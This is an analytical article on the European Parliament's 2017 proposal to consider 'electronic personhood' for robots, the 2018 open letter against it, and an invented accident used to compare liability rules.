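# The Foundation for Responsible Robotics and the EU debate on electronic personhood for robots

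## What the European Parliament proposed in 2017

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission, the EU's executive, to consider whether the most sophisticated robots should one day become "electronic persons", themselves responsible for the damage they cause. Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist who had launched the Foundation for Responsible Robotics with the ethicist Aimee van Wynsberghe in December 2015, signed an open letter against the idea in April 2018. The dispute was partly about what the Parliament had asked for.

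### The legal terms

Legal personality is the capacity to hold rights or duties in law. Both humans and companies have it. A company can own a factory, sign a contract and be sued, and it ordinarily pays damages from its own assets rather than its shareholders'. Lawmakers gave companies legal personality because it was convenient for trade, not because companies have minds.

A robot has no legal personality. If a robot arm breaks a worker's wrist, the worker has to find a human or a company to claim from and a legal ground for the claim. Under fault liability, the worker must show that someone acted carelessly or intentionally, for instance that a technician skipped a safety check. Strict liability requires proof of the damage and its cause, but not of anyone's fault. Product liability makes a producer liable for damage caused by a defective product. The EU directive that governed it in 2017,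 which dated from 1985, required the injured person to prove the damage, the defect and the link between the two, but not that the producer had been careless.

### From draft to vote

As a rule, only the Commission can propose an EU law. Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets the Parliament ask for a proposal if a majority of all its members agree (376 of 751 in 2017). The Commission may decline, but as EU Reporter's *Robots and artificial intelligence* (2017) noted, it must give its reasons. The resolution on robots was such a request. It was not binding and changed no country's law.

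Mady Delvaux, a Luxembourg Socialist and former minister, chaired the Parliament's working group on robotics and wrote the first draft, dated 31 May 2016. She told Weng (2016), in *A European perspective on robot law*, that the groundwork came from RoboLaw, a Commission-funded research project on robot regulation. Six other committees gave opinions, and Parltrack, a website that tracks the Parliament's files, lists 926 amendments. The legal affairs committee approved a revised text on 12 January 2017 by 17 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, and the full Parliament voted on 16 February.

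Sources disagree about the result of that last vote. The procedure file, the European Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics*, gives 451 to 138 with 20 abstentions. Agence Europe's *European Parliament rejects idea of basic universal income* (2017) gives 396 to 123 with 85 abstentions. Agence Europe is right, since the Polish edition of the official minutes, the European Parliament's *Protokół posiedzenia w dniu 16 lutego 2017 r* (2017), records the same count for the resolution as a whole. The other count is from a separate vote, two lines higher in the same table, on whether to keep the word "strictly" in one of the recitals (the numbered reasons at the head of the text). Whoever filled in the procedure file probably copied the wrong line. The difference matters a little, because 396 votes cleared the required majority by only 20.

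Delvaux was unhappy with the outcome on basic income and robot taxes, not on electronic persons. Members had rejected a call for debate on a basic income by 328 votes to 286. They had also removed a recital that raised the possibility of a tax on work done by robots, which was in the committee's version, the European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017). Agence Europe quoted her complaint on Twitter that a "coalition of the right" had refused an open debate.

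### The reasoning

The European Parliament made its case for new rules in recitals AA to AI of the adopted text, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017). It first defined autonomy as the ability to make decisions and carry them out without outside control. Members added that this autonomy is "of a purely technological nature", so the argument does not depend on robots being conscious or deserving anything.

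The Parliament argued that the more autonomous a robot is, the less sense it makes to treat it as a simple tool of its maker, owner or user. Existing law works when a claimant can trace the robot's act to a particular human who could have foreseen and avoided it. This is harder when the robot learns from its own experience. Suppose a delivery robot has taught itself a short cut across a car park and knocks someone down there. The programmer did not write that route, the owner did not order it, and neither may have had any reason to expect it. In recital AF the Parliament concluded that the traditional rules "will not suffice" in such cases, since they would not identify who must pay.

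The argument is strong against fault liability, which depends on what somebody ought to have foreseen, but much weaker against strict liability, where foresight does not matter. The Parliament partly conceded this when it accepted that manufacturers, operators, owners or users could be strictly liable for what a robot does (recital AD) and that product liability already applied to robots (recital AE). In recital AH, it responded that the 1985 directive covers only manufacturing defects and leaves the injured person with a heavy burden of proof. It was right about the burden of proof but read the directive's coverage too narrowly. Article 6 treats a product as defective when it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, so a bad design or a missing warning can also make a product defective.

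Members of the Parliament were also worried about contracts. Recital AG describes machines that choose whom to deal with, negotiate terms and conclude agreements, and members thought the ordinary rules of contract did not apply to such machines. This worry helps to explain why electronic personhood was meant to cover more than accidents.

Recital AC then raises the question of whether the law needs a new category for robots, "with its own specific features and implications", but does not answer it.

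### The six options of paragraph 59

Paragraph 59 is where the electronic person appears, as the last item on a list. The Parliament called on the Commission, when it came to assess the impact of a future law, to "explore, analyse and consider the implications of all possible legal solutions". It gave six examples:

- (a) Compulsory insurance for some categories of robot. Producers or owners would have to buy cover, much as car owners do. Paragraph 57 notes one difference: motor insurance covers human acts and failures, while a robot scheme would have to take account of everyone in the chain who might be responsible.
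- (b) A compensation fund, which would pay when no insurance covered the damage. The wording implies that the fund would "not only" do this, but the adopted sentence never says what else it would do.
- (c) Limited liability for a manufacturer, programmer, owner or user who pays into a fund, or who joins with others in taking out insurance.
- (d) A choice between one general fund for all smart autonomous robots and a separate fund for each category. The Commission would also consider whether contributors should pay once, when the robot goes on sale, or regularly during its working life.
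- (e) A public EU register. Each robot would carry a number, and anyone dealing with it could look up its fund, who had contributed, and any limit on liability for damage to property.
- (f) In the long run, a specific legal status for robots, so that at least the most sophisticated autonomous ones could be electronic persons.

The first five options leave responsibility with humans and companies and are mostly meant to ensure there is money to pay a claim. They also resemble parts of company law, since a company has a register entry, a pool of assets and, usually, owners with limited liability. Option (f) would go further and make the robot itself the party that owes the money.

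Delvaux's draft went further. It provided for electronic persons with "specific rights and obligations", including an obligation to make good any damage. The adopted text drops the rights and keeps only that duty, so that such persons would be "responsible for making good any damage they may cause". It also adds the words "in the long run" and refers to "possibly applying" electronic personality to robots that make autonomous decisions or deal independently with third parties, where the draft would have applied it. These changes were made in committee. The only amendments to (f) that the minutes list for the plenary vote were two identical ones to delete it, so the plenary adopted the committee's wording.

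Even so, removing "rights" did not make the proposal clear. An entity that has to pay damages must be able to own money or benefit from a fund. Option (f) does not specify where the money would come from, who would represent the robot in court, which robots count as the most sophisticated, or whether the maker and owner would remain liable alongside the electronic person.

The European Parliament minutes show that members voted 313 to 285, with 20 abstentions, against deleting the electronic person from the resolution. If fifteen of them had changed sides, the deletion would have passed. Far more members accepted that there was a problem than wanted even to study this remedy. The recital that called the traditional rules insufficient passed by 547 votes to 45, and the wording on whether robots need a new legal category passed by 433 to 170.

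The vote on deletion did not split neatly between left and right either. According to Parltrack's breakdown, 20 Polish members of the centre-right European People's Party voted to keep option (f), one voted to delete it and two abstained, while the party's German members voted 16 to 12 for deletion. Most of Delvaux's Socialist group backed her, but 17 of its Italian members did not, and the German and French Greens voted for deletion.

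### The limits the Parliament set

Several other passages narrow what option (f) could mean. In paragraph 56 the European Parliament noted that "at least at the present stage the responsibility must ...". Members voted separately on the words "at least at the present stage" and kept them. Without those words, the paragraph would have ruled out what Parliament asked the Commission to examine in option (f), rather than leaving it open for later.

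Paragraph 56 also has a rule for dividing responsibility among humans. Once the responsible parties are identified, their liability should be proportional to the instructions they gave the robot and to its degree of autonomy. The longer the robot's training and the greater its capacity to learn, the more responsibility its trainer should bear. The Parliament warned against confusing skills that come from training with those a robot learns strictly by itself, but did not explain how a court would tell them apart.

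Under paragraph 52, whatever solution the EU chose, the law should not restrict the type or amount of damages an injured person can recover, or the forms of compensation, merely because a non-human agent caused the harm. This does not cover damage to property. Read together with option (c), this means that a manufacturer who paid into a fund might have its liability capped for damage to a car, but its liability for an injured hand could not be capped merely because a robot caused the injury.

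In paragraph 53, the Parliament left the choice between the two main models of liability, strict liability and what it called risk management, to an "in-depth evaluation" by the Commission. Risk management focuses on the person best placed to reduce the risk and deal with its consequences, rather than the person who was negligent. Under both models, a human or a company pays.

The resolution's annex gives the clearest sign of the Parliament's priorities. In paragraph 65, the Parliament asks for a directive following the annex's recommendations, so the annex is the closest thing in the resolution to a draft law. It recommends a register, an obligatory insurance scheme and a supplementary fund. Its part on civil liability does not mention electronic persons, and its code of conduct for engineers treats "humans, not robots, as the responsible agents". The Parliament wanted insurance and a fund,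 and it wanted the Commission to consider electronic personality. Reports that it had voted to make robots persons conflated these two requests.

### How Delvaux explained it, and who objected

Within weeks of the draft, the German engineering industry association VDMA, whose members include Siemens and the robot maker Kuka, objected that the plans were too complicated and too early. Patrick Schwarzkopf, who ran its robotics and automation department, told reporters at a Munich trade fair in June 2016 that electronic persons might come in fifty years but not in ten. He expected the plans to create bureaucracy that would hold robotics back, though he accepted that self-driving cars would soon need a legal framework.

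Delvaux's own account the following month was fairly similar. When Weng asked why robots needed a new status, she asked in return whether an owner should still be liable for damage done by a smart robot that decides for itself. She said an "e-personality" was a possible way forward for robots with more advanced intelligence and the ability to learn. But self-driving cars and drones came first, and the new status "could be an option later, in a second step". She and Schwarzkopf agreed on this order but disagreed about whether the new status belonged in a text addressed to the Commission at all.

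By the plenary debate of 15 February 2017, Mady Delvaux was giving electronic personhood less emphasis, and her opening speech did not mention it. The European Parliament's *Przepisy prawa cywilnego dotyczące robotyki* (2017), the verbatim record of the debate, shows that she began by clarifying, in French, that robots are not humans and that there was no question of equating the two. She named strict liability and risk management as the two options for liability, and said that the essential thing was to compensate for the damage.

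Dita Charanzová, a Czech liberal, told the chamber that it must reject the creation of electronic persons and that to think of robots as humans was "pure science fiction", though Delvaux had just disowned that idea. Kaja Kallas, an Estonian liberal, raised an objection that did not depend on whether robots resemble people. She argued that users would have no reason to be active, responsible consumers if the law shifted all responsibility onto robots or their manufacturers, and she applied this objection equally to strict liability and electronic personality. Carlos Moedas, replying for the Commission, did not address electronic personality. He said that officials were already evaluating the 1985 directive and asked for broader consultation before anyone drew conclusions about new laws.

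## The Foundation's position and the 2018 open letter

The Foundation for Responsible Robotics was fourteen months old when the Parliament voted. Sharkey and van Wynsberghe launched it in London on 11 December 2015. The Science Media Centre's *media launch of Foundation for Responsible Robotics* puts the founding group at 25 scholars. Sharkey chaired the executive board and van Wynsberghe, then a philosopher of technology at the University of Twente, was president. They thought governments and companies saw robots as a source of growth and acknowledged possible harms, including mass unemployment and human rights violations, without taking them seriously. Sauer (2016), in *ICRAC and the responsible robotics revolution*, quoted the founders' plans to develop codes of conduct for designing and making robots and to press for national and international rules.

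*Robot revolution raises urgent societal issues not yet addressed by policy* (Parkin, 2015), the University of Sheffield's announcement of the Foundation's launch, gives van Wynsberghe's founding principle: "Robots are only as responsible as the humans who build and use them." Opposition to electronic personhood follows fairly naturally from this principle. If a robot has no responsibility of its own, a law that makes it "responsible" for damage either creates a fiction or takes responsibility away from the humans who have it.

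But the principle is moral, and the Parliament had asked about law. Companies, like robots, have no conscience, but they are still legally required to pay their debts. Someone could therefore accept the principle and still favour electronic personhood purely as a way to hold money and pay claims. To reject that too, one must also argue that humans would take less care if the robot owed the money.

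Van Wynsberghe discussed the principle at greater length in "Responsible Robotics and Responsibility Attribution", a chapter in *Robotics, AI, and Humanity* (edited by von Braun, Archer and colleagues, 2021). She examines the "problem of many hands", in which so many people design, build, sell, install and regulate a robot that it is hard to call any one of them responsible for what it does. Responsibility is even harder to assign when the robot can learn. Some writers argue that a "responsibility gap" opens when nobody can predict or control a machine, and a few would fill the gap by holding the machine responsible. Van Wynsberghe sides with their critics, who argue that engineers have a professional duty for what they release even if they cannot control it afterwards, and that a society would not flourish if no human had to answer for what robots do.

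She proposes that an organisation work out which ethical problems a robot may raise and name, in advance, the people responsible for solving them. Who they are will depend on the type of robot, its stage of development, the sector that will use it and how the user acquires it. For example, if a delivery robot can teach itself a short cut across a car park, someone at the company would be responsible for asking before launch where it might learn to drive.

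This is mostly about preventing harm, whereas paragraph 59 of the resolution was about paying for it. Van Wynsberghe argues for human responsibility without discussing the resolution, and she distinguishes moral from legal responsibility. She also holds that a company is morally responsible only through the individuals in it. Companies are still legal persons, so her argument alone does not rule out legal personhood for robots. It does give a reason for caution, because an electronic person would be one more party for the people involved to blame.

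### Who wrote the letter and who signed it

Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois and a member of the ethics committee of the CNRS, France's national research centre, wrote the open letter in March 2018, according to *Legal Status of Robots* (2018) on Utrecht University's RENFORCE Blog. She also collected the signatures. In her appeal to colleagues, *Robotics and AI Open Letter to the European Commission*, Nevejans (2018) explained that the Commission was drafting its first strategy on AI and robotics, which might include legal personality for robots, and that she wanted to "fight against this drift". She overstated what the Parliament had done, telling them it had proposed adopting legal personality for robots. The Irish Times' *Robotics experts tell EU to stop relying on science fiction* names Jean-Claude Juncker, then the Commission's president, among the addressees.

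Sharkey signed the letter, and Gizmodo gave the Foundation as his affiliation. His best-known remark on the subject is in Delcker's Politico article *Europe divided over robot 'personhood'* (2018), where he called the Parliament's position "a slimy way of manufacturers getting out of their responsibility". Whether electronic personality would let manufacturers avoid responsibility depends on how the legal status would work. The evidence that they wanted it for that reason is mixed. Delcker reported that some manufacturers were among those pushing for the change, but the German engineering association to which Kuka belongs had objected to it since 2016.

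Sharkey was speaking for himself. There is no known record of van Wynsberghe or the Foundation signing the letter, or of the Foundation issuing a statement on electronic personhood. Organisations could sign, and the Greek digital rights group Homo Digitalis did, through its president, Elpida Vamvaka. But press reports named only a few signatories, so a name's absence from them is weak evidence that the person or organisation did not sign.

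Reports give different numbers of signatories because people kept signing. Nevejans had more than 100 names when she sent out her appeal, and she warned that new ones might not appear on the website right away. Delcker reported 156 experts from 14 countries on 11 April. Two days later, Hansens reported 162 in the Agence Europe article *Mady Delvaux says European Parliament does not want to give robots human rights*. UP Magazine's *Is there any legal liability for robots?* gives 220, and a RENFORCE Blog post gives 257 by 8 June. The blogger, a late signatory, attended a seminar in Utrecht on 28 May and concluded that the Parliament should have drafted paragraph 59(f) more cautiously, which is a milder complaint than the letter's.

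### Overvalued robots

The letter starts by supporting EU-wide rules for robotics and AI. According to Delcker's article, the signatories argue that existing civil law is sufficient, but the text that UP Magazine printed does not include that claim. Cuddy's Euronews article, *Robot rights violate human rights, experts warn EU*, quotes a sentence dismissing the new status as "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic", which is also missing from the UP Magazine text. More than one version of the letter probably circulated.

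The signatories argued that the case for electronic persons rests on the incorrect claim that liability for damage caused by robots would be impossible to prove. They objected on technical grounds that this claim involved "an overvaluation of the actual capabilities of even the most advanced robots", and they blamed science fiction and sensational press announcements. The complaint about science fiction had some basis. Delvaux's draft had treated Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics as rules for designers, producers and operators until robots become self-aware, if they ever do. Asimov invented the laws for his short stories. Nevejans (2016) had pointed out to the Parliament's legal affairs committee, in *European Civil Law Rules in Robotics*, that he kept them vague to make the plots more interesting and meant them for robots, not people.

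Still, option (f) was about the long run, so the limits of robots in 2018 could not settle the question, and that part of the letter was bound to become outdated. The liability problem also does not require human-like intelligence, since a robot with a single narrow skill can still learn to do something its maker did not foresee. Kate Darling, a robot ethics researcher who was not involved in the letter, gave a better answer when she told Gizmodo that unpredictable behaviour is not new. Cats also make autonomous decisions, she said, but nobody holds them legally responsible.

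Sharkey objected to how Sophia, a humanoid show robot that first appeared in March 2016, was presented to governments. Saudi Arabia made it a citizen in 2017, the United Nations gave it a title, and it opened the Munich Security Conference in 2018. Sharkey told Delcker that he did not mind show robots as such, but that taking one to the UN gave countries the wrong idea of what robots and AI could do. He said it was also dangerous for lawmakers, who believed what they saw "because they're not engineers". In Forbes that November, *Mama Mia It's Sophia* (Sharkey, 2018) described growing accusations that hype about such robots misrepresented AI to the public and policymakers.

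Sophia is a weak explanation for the 2017 resolution. Delvaux published her draft only two months after the robot first appeared and credited the groundwork to a research project, and the Parliament voted before Saudi Arabia made its announcement. Sharkey's warning is more plausible as a worry about what the Commission might do next.

### Whether liability can be proved

The signatories fairly paraphrased the Parliament's conclusion in recital AF before calling it incorrect. But they responded mainly by arguing that robots' capabilities had been exaggerated, and did not say whom an injured person could sue.

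In her 2016 study, Nevejans discusses who could be liable for damage caused by a robot. The producer could be liable under the 1985 directive if it gave too little warning of the robot's dangers or if the safety systems were deficient. If the robot came with open-source software and a harmful application caused the damage, the person who programmed that application should in principle be liable. If the damage happened while the robot was in use or still learning, its user or owner should in principle be liable.

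The study also expresses less certainty than the letter. Nevejans accepted that the cause of an accident may be harder to establish when a robot learns by itself, and that whole chapters of liability law might need rethinking. She wrote that even under strict liability it would "remain tricky" to decide who was ultimately responsible. The Parliament had therefore found a real difficulty, which the letter too readily attributed to a misunderstanding of robots.

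Nevejans's better argument was that declaring a robot liable produces no money for the victim when the responsible human is hard to find. She thought compulsory insurance, perhaps combined with a compensation fund, would be far more effective, and she cited the other options on Delvaux's own list.

### The three legal models

Nevejans and her co-signatories ended their argument by rejecting each of three existing models for a robot's legal status.

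The first model was the natural person, or human being. The signatories argued that a robot with that status would hold human rights, such as the rights to dignity, integrity, remuneration and citizenship, and that this would conflict with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and the European Convention on Human Rights. James Hughes, a sociologist at the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, told Gizmodo that this reasoning was circular, since it amounted to saying that giving a robot human rights would violate human rights. He added that if the signatories meant a robot's rights might clash with a human's, that is true of all rights. A simpler objection is that the Parliament had not suggested this model. Companies have legal personality without a right to dignity or citizenship.

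The signatories objected to the second model, the company, on the grounds that people run a company and act on its behalf, whereas nobody does this for a robot. The third model was the trust, in which a trustee manages property for someone else's benefit. The signatories said that this model was complex, would not solve the question of liability, and would still need a human trustee in the last resort.

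These last two objections seem to contradict each other. The first is that a robot cannot resemble a company because it has no human behind it, and the second is that it cannot have a trust because a trust would require a human. The 2016 study shows how they were meant to fit together. Nevejans argued that if a human represents the robot, that human is the real legal actor and the electronic person is a sophisticated mechanism that serves no purpose, and that if nobody represents it, the law relies on a machine with no will of its own to perform legal acts.

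The word "pointless" is doubtful, because humans run every company too, and lawmakers still found it useful to give companies legal personality. Stefania Lucchetti, a Milan corporate lawyer who wanted robots to have legal personality "like companies have", could have accepted a human representative without giving up her case. So could Delvaux, who told Delcker that a robot should remain a machine with a human backing it. It was also odd for Sharkey to sign the statement that no humans stand behind a robot, given the Foundation's principle. The statement makes more sense if it means only that nobody would direct a fully autonomous robot as directors run a company.

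Even if all three objections succeeded, they would not rule out option (f), which concerned a "specific" status, meaning one made for robots. Ugo Pagallo, a jurist at the University of Turin, replied along these lines in *Apples, oranges, robots* (2018). He distinguished legal persons, which have rights and duties of their own, from "accountable agents", which can create rights and obligations in business without being persons. His example was ancient Rome, where enslaved people were legally things but did much of the trading. A master could let a slave do business with a separate fund, the peculium, which gave the slave's trading partners something to claim against and kept a bad bargain from ruining the master. Pagallo did not recommend copying Rome. He thought the usefulness of such a status for AI was an empirical question, and he pointed to Japan's special zones as a way to experiment.

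Pagallo is right that the elimination is incomplete, so the letter does not prove that every possible status would be wrong. His alternative, however, suits contracts better than accidents. A merchant could ask how much was in the fund and refuse to trade, but a pedestrian does not choose which robot runs into her, and a fund that caps what its owner owes may leave her worse off. Anyone proposing a status for accidents would have to say what it consisted of, and option (f) contained no such description.

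### Delvaux's reply

Delvaux answered in a press release on 13 April, which Hansens summarised. She said that the Parliament had never intended to give robots human rights, and that her report did not call for a legal status but only asked the Commission to study the implications of one. She personally preferred the risk-based approach in paragraph 53, which makes the person best placed to prevent a risk responsible for it. She said that the experts had read only part of the report, which was all the more surprising because some of them had contributed to the work leading up to it.

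Delvaux was right about the adopted text. The letter quotes paragraph 59(f) as a "recommendation" and leaves out the paragraph's opening words, in which Parliament asks the Commission only to consider the options. It also leaves out paragraph 56, which keeps responsibility with humans for now.

Her own draft had given the critics more to object to, because it gave electronic persons rights as well as obligations. Nevejans noted in 2016 that its clause on the compensation fund explored the idea of paying robots. This is probably where the letter's "right to remuneration" came from, and it would also explain the stray "not only" in the adopted clause on the fund. On rights, the signatories were partly objecting to a version that the committee had already amended.

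Delvaux's stated preference is consistent with her other statements. She told EU Reporter that a status like a company's was "not for tomorrow", and that under strict liability the manufacturer should pay because it is best placed to limit the damage. Two days before the press release, Delcker reported her as saying she was not sure electronic personality was a good idea, but was increasingly convinced that existing law was insufficient. Her main aim had been to start a public debate.

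Her remark about contributors is true of Nevejans, who wrote the letter. Nevejans had written her study at the request of the legal affairs committee and finished it in October 2016, three months before the committee voted. Other signatories may also have contributed, since Delvaux said in Robohub's *The robot economy interview with Mady Delvaux* that her working group met monthly and invited experts. But Nevejans had not changed her mind. In a section of her study headed "Incongruity of establishing robots as liable legal persons", she made the arguments about human rights, companies and science fiction that reappear in the letter, and asked whether a farm robot could demand leave. She had plainly read more than part of the draft, because she commended its attempt to create a liability regime for autonomous robots. The committee kept the electronic person on the list despite her objections.

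Alan Winfield, a professor of robotics at the University of the West of England, had taken a more generous view of the Parliament's work a year before the letter. In *Thoughts on the EU's draft report on robotics* (Robohub, 2017), he called it a great shame that most headlines had been about personhood, because the report had "much else to commend it". He liked the code of ethical conduct for roboticists, the call for risk assessments in funding proposals, the emphasis on transparency and the plan for a European agency to recommend standards. He could see why personhood had come up in connection with liability, but he thought it "the solution to a problem that doesn't exist". He also noted that the report's own code makes humans, not robots, the responsible agents, a position very close to the one van Wynsberghe had taken at the Foundation's launch.

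## Who pays when a robot injures someone: the liability arguments tested on one accident

The open letter did not say whom an injured person could sue, and the Parliament did not say where an electronic person would get its money. An invented accident, with round figures to keep the sums easy, shows how much depends on both. The delivery robot discussed earlier, which teaches itself a short cut across a car park, knocks down a pedestrian there. Her lost earnings, care and pain come to €800,000. One robot in 10,000 causes such an accident during its working life, and an electronic person would hold €200,000.

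### What the pedestrian receives

Under fault liability, the pedestrian receives nothing if she cannot prove that the programmer or the delivery company was careless. This gap worried the Parliament, but it may be narrower than it looks, because she does not have to prove that anyone foresaw this particular short cut. She could argue that it was careless to let a robot learn new routes near pedestrians without supervision. Her success may depend as much on obtaining the company's records as on how autonomous the robot was.

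Under strict liability, she can claim €800,000 without proving fault, and the law determines who pays. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies (2019), in *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies*, named delivery robots among the machines whose operators might be strictly liable. She could also claim against the producer under product liability if she proved a defect. In either case, a start-up with few assets and no insurance might not be able to pay €800,000.

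If only the electronic person is liable, she receives €200,000 and bears the other €600,000 herself. If the law also requires insurance for the full amount, she receives €800,000, as she would from a solvent defendant under strict liability.

The table also shows the effect on the producer, assuming that the producer bears the strict liability, funds the electronic person and pays the premiums. The expected cost is the chance of an accident multiplied by what the producer would pay.

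| Rule | Pedestrian receives | Producer's expected cost per robot | Is a €50 fix worth buying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault liability, no fault proved | €0 | €0 | No |
| Strict liability | €800,000 | €80 | Yes |
| Electronic person alone | €200,000 | €20 | No |
| Electronic person with full compulsory insurance | €800,000 | €80, as premiums | Yes, if the premium falls with the risk |

### Whether the producer makes the robot safer

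The fix in the last column could be a €50 sensor that prevents the accident. A producer with an expected loss of €80 per robot saves money by fitting it. If the producer can lose only the electronic person's €200,000, the expected loss is only €20 per robot, and the sensor costs the producer more than it saves.

For a fleet of 10,000 robots, the sensors cost €500,000 and prevent one accident on average. The producer saves €300,000 by fitting them if its liability is uncapped, but with the cap it saves the same amount by leaving them off, and the pedestrian bears €600,000 of the damage. The electronic person would have to hold more than €500,000 before fitting the sensors saved the producer money.

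This is moral hazard, in which a party has less reason to take care because someone else bears the cost of its risks. It is the serious argument behind Sharkey's remark about manufacturers "getting out of their responsibility". Nevejans told Delcker that legal personhood would "erase the responsibility of manufacturers". "Erase" is too strong for this example, since the producer still stands to lose €20 per robot, but it has lost three quarters of its financial reason to take care.

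Defenders of electronic personhood can reply that a legal cap on the pedestrian's claim would have contradicted paragraph 52 of the Parliament's 2017 resolution, which opposed limiting damages for personal injury merely because a robot caused it. However, paragraph 52 does not ensure that she can collect the damages she is awarded. A court could award her €800,000 against an electronic person that has €200,000. For her to receive the full amount, lawmakers would still have to make someone else liable for the rest or require enough insurance.

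Insurance can pay the pedestrian and also restore the producer's incentive to fit the sensor. Leaving aside the insurer's own costs, a fair premium is €80 without the sensor and nothing with it, so the producer spends €50 to save €80. This works only if the insurer can tell which robots are safer. Claims records are a poor guide to rare accidents, since a fleet of 10,000 robots without the sensor has about a 37% chance of having none. Unless the insurer inspected the robots, it would end up charging careful and careless producers the same. Insurers face this difficulty under ordinary strict liability too, so the objection is not specific to electronic persons.

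The comparison also depends on what the pedestrian could claim without electronic personality. Under fault liability, if nobody can prove fault, she receives nothing and the producer has no financial reason to buy the sensor. In that case, an electronic person with €200,000 improves both compensation and safety. However, a court that learned of the €50 sensor might decide that leaving it off was careless, and she would then win under fault liability. The critics' charge is therefore right if electronic personality replaces strict liability or a fault claim that the victim could have won, but not if the robot's fund is added to them. The Parliament did not settle whether the fund would replace these claims or add to them.

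More recent work suggests that the moral hazard is worse for AI than for a single robot. Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank treats AI personhood as a grant of limited liability, in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026). Owners can create AI entities at almost no cost, so they can split their business among many entities that each hold little money. The invented fleet already has this problem. If each of its 10,000 robots held €200,000, the pedestrian could reach only that amount out of the fleet's €2 billion.

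Zucca also worries that many entities may run on the same underlying model, so one defect can cause harm across all of them at once. An insurer that collected €80 from each of the 10,000 robots would have €800,000, enough for one accident. If a faulty update sent a hundred robots into pedestrians in the same week, the claims would come to €80 million. The model developer's incentives then matter most, but under current rules the developer bears only a small fraction of such harm. Capital requirements may not help much, because rules that require insurers to survive 99.5% of outcomes can leave almost no reward for preventing rarer disasters.

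Zucca accepts that limited liability for AI entities could be compatible with proper care if the law added together the liabilities of entities under common control, and if developers were liable for defects in their models and held capital to cover that liability. These conditions would return much of the liability to the companies that electronic personhood might have relieved of it.

### The case for making the robot liable

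Advocates of robot personhood usually compare robots to companies. Stefania Lucchetti, the corporate lawyer who wanted robots to have a personality "like companies have", told Delcker that the existing model, in which the manufacturer, the owner or both are liable, would become defunct once robots were fully autonomous. If an algorithm makes its own decision, she asked, who should be responsible for it? Lawmakers also worried about "black boxes", systems whose decisions are so hard to reconstruct that a claimant cannot attribute them to anyone. Some advocates imagined a robot that would build up wealth as it worked and use that wealth to fund compulsory insurance.

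Opacity is a good reason not to make victims prove fault, but a weaker reason to make the robot pay, since a strictly liable operator would owe the pedestrian €800,000 even if no one could explain why the robot took the short cut. If the robot's earnings paid for its insurance, the owner would in effect be paying, because those earnings would otherwise go to the owner. A robot that injured someone soon after entering service might also not have earned anything yet.

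The company comparison also combines legal personhood with limited liability, which can be separated, and the critics' strongest objection is to limited liability. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, describes the two as the key features of the modern corporation. Personhood makes a company legally separate from its owners, while limited liability protects the owners from its debts. A law could let the pedestrian sue the robot and still make the producer pay whatever the robot could not. She would then receive the full €800,000, and the producer would buy the sensor.

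Limited liability for companies helped large ventures raise money from many investors who would not have risked everything they owned. A delivery company can already raise money this way. Limiting its liability again for each robot would attract few new investors and leave injured pedestrians with more of the loss.

Some of what the defenders want may already be possible. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites law professor Shawn Bayern's argument that, under existing statutes, a limited liability company's operating agreement can give legal effect to an algorithm's decisions. An autonomous system could then direct a company without any new law. If Bayern is right, such a company could hold a robot's money and appear in court, but it could also be as short of money as an electronic person.

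Lawrence Solum, an American law professor, considered the problem of a defendant without property long before the Parliament did. In *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (1992), he imagined an AI trustee that managed investments and asked how it could compensate the beneficiaries if it was careless. He answered that it could buy insurance, perhaps more cheaply than a human trustee could, and so could, for practical purposes, bear the liability.

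Solum was less sure about deliberate wrongdoing, because insurance may not cover it and nobody can jail a program. Still, he argued that the imagined system could not steal, so there was nothing to deter, and that corporations can be criminally liable although they aren't human either. He called the question theoretical at the time, and he was testing the idea rather than proposing a law. His insurance argument is an answer to the claim that an AI could never pay, but it is not a reason to make the AI, rather than its owner, the insured party.

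*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), by Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto, offers a more ambitious defence. It sets aside whether an AI is conscious and treats personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that lawmakers can assign separately, so an AI could face sanctions without having a vote. The paper's model is maritime law, where a court can arrest a ship and have it sold to pay a claim, because its owners may be abroad or hidden behind shell companies.

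Leibo and colleagues expect the same difficulty with AI agents, which may combine one company's base model with another's further training and a third's data. If the delivery robot were built this way, having a single defendant would spare the pedestrian from working out which company's part had failed. But a strictly liable operator would also give her a single defendant, and could then recover money from its suppliers. The ship comparison also depends on ships being valuable. Selling a used delivery robot would cover very little of the €800,000, so Leibo and colleagues also have to rely on their proposal that agents hold registered capital or insurance. They compare this to the Roman peculium, which Pagallo had also discussed.

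They considered a simpler rule, that every AI must have a human or a company responsible for it, and found it insufficient. An agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers could keep running after its owner died, or its owner could hide behind anonymous companies. A registered fund would help after an owner's death if the owner had already set it up. It would help less when the owner is hidden, because an owner hiding from liability is unlikely to register the agent and put up capital for it.

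*Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) makes a related argument for personhood, which is that rules keeping a responsible human identifiable cannot replace accountability "when no human ever was in the loop in any meaningful sense". The argument is persuasive about blame but less so about compensation, because strict liability does not require anyone to have been in the loop. The delivery company would pay because it put the robot on the street and profited from it.

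### Why the money matters more than the status

Joanna Bryson, an AI researcher, argued against robot personhood in a 2017 paper with the law professors Mihailis Diamantis and Tom Grant. Bryson (2018) later wrote that the two lawyers had influenced the paper far more than she had. The three accepted that lawmakers could make a robot a legal person. They objected that people would use robots to shield themselves from liability, and that a robot with no human directing it might violate people's rights without anyone being able to hold it to account.

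One of their examples was the International Tin Council, which a group of states had set up to try to control the tin market. When the price of tin collapsed, the Council could not pay its debts. Its creditors tried to recover the money from the member states, but the English courts found no legal basis for making the states pay. Once the robot's €200,000 had gone, the pedestrian could be in the same position as the Council's creditors.

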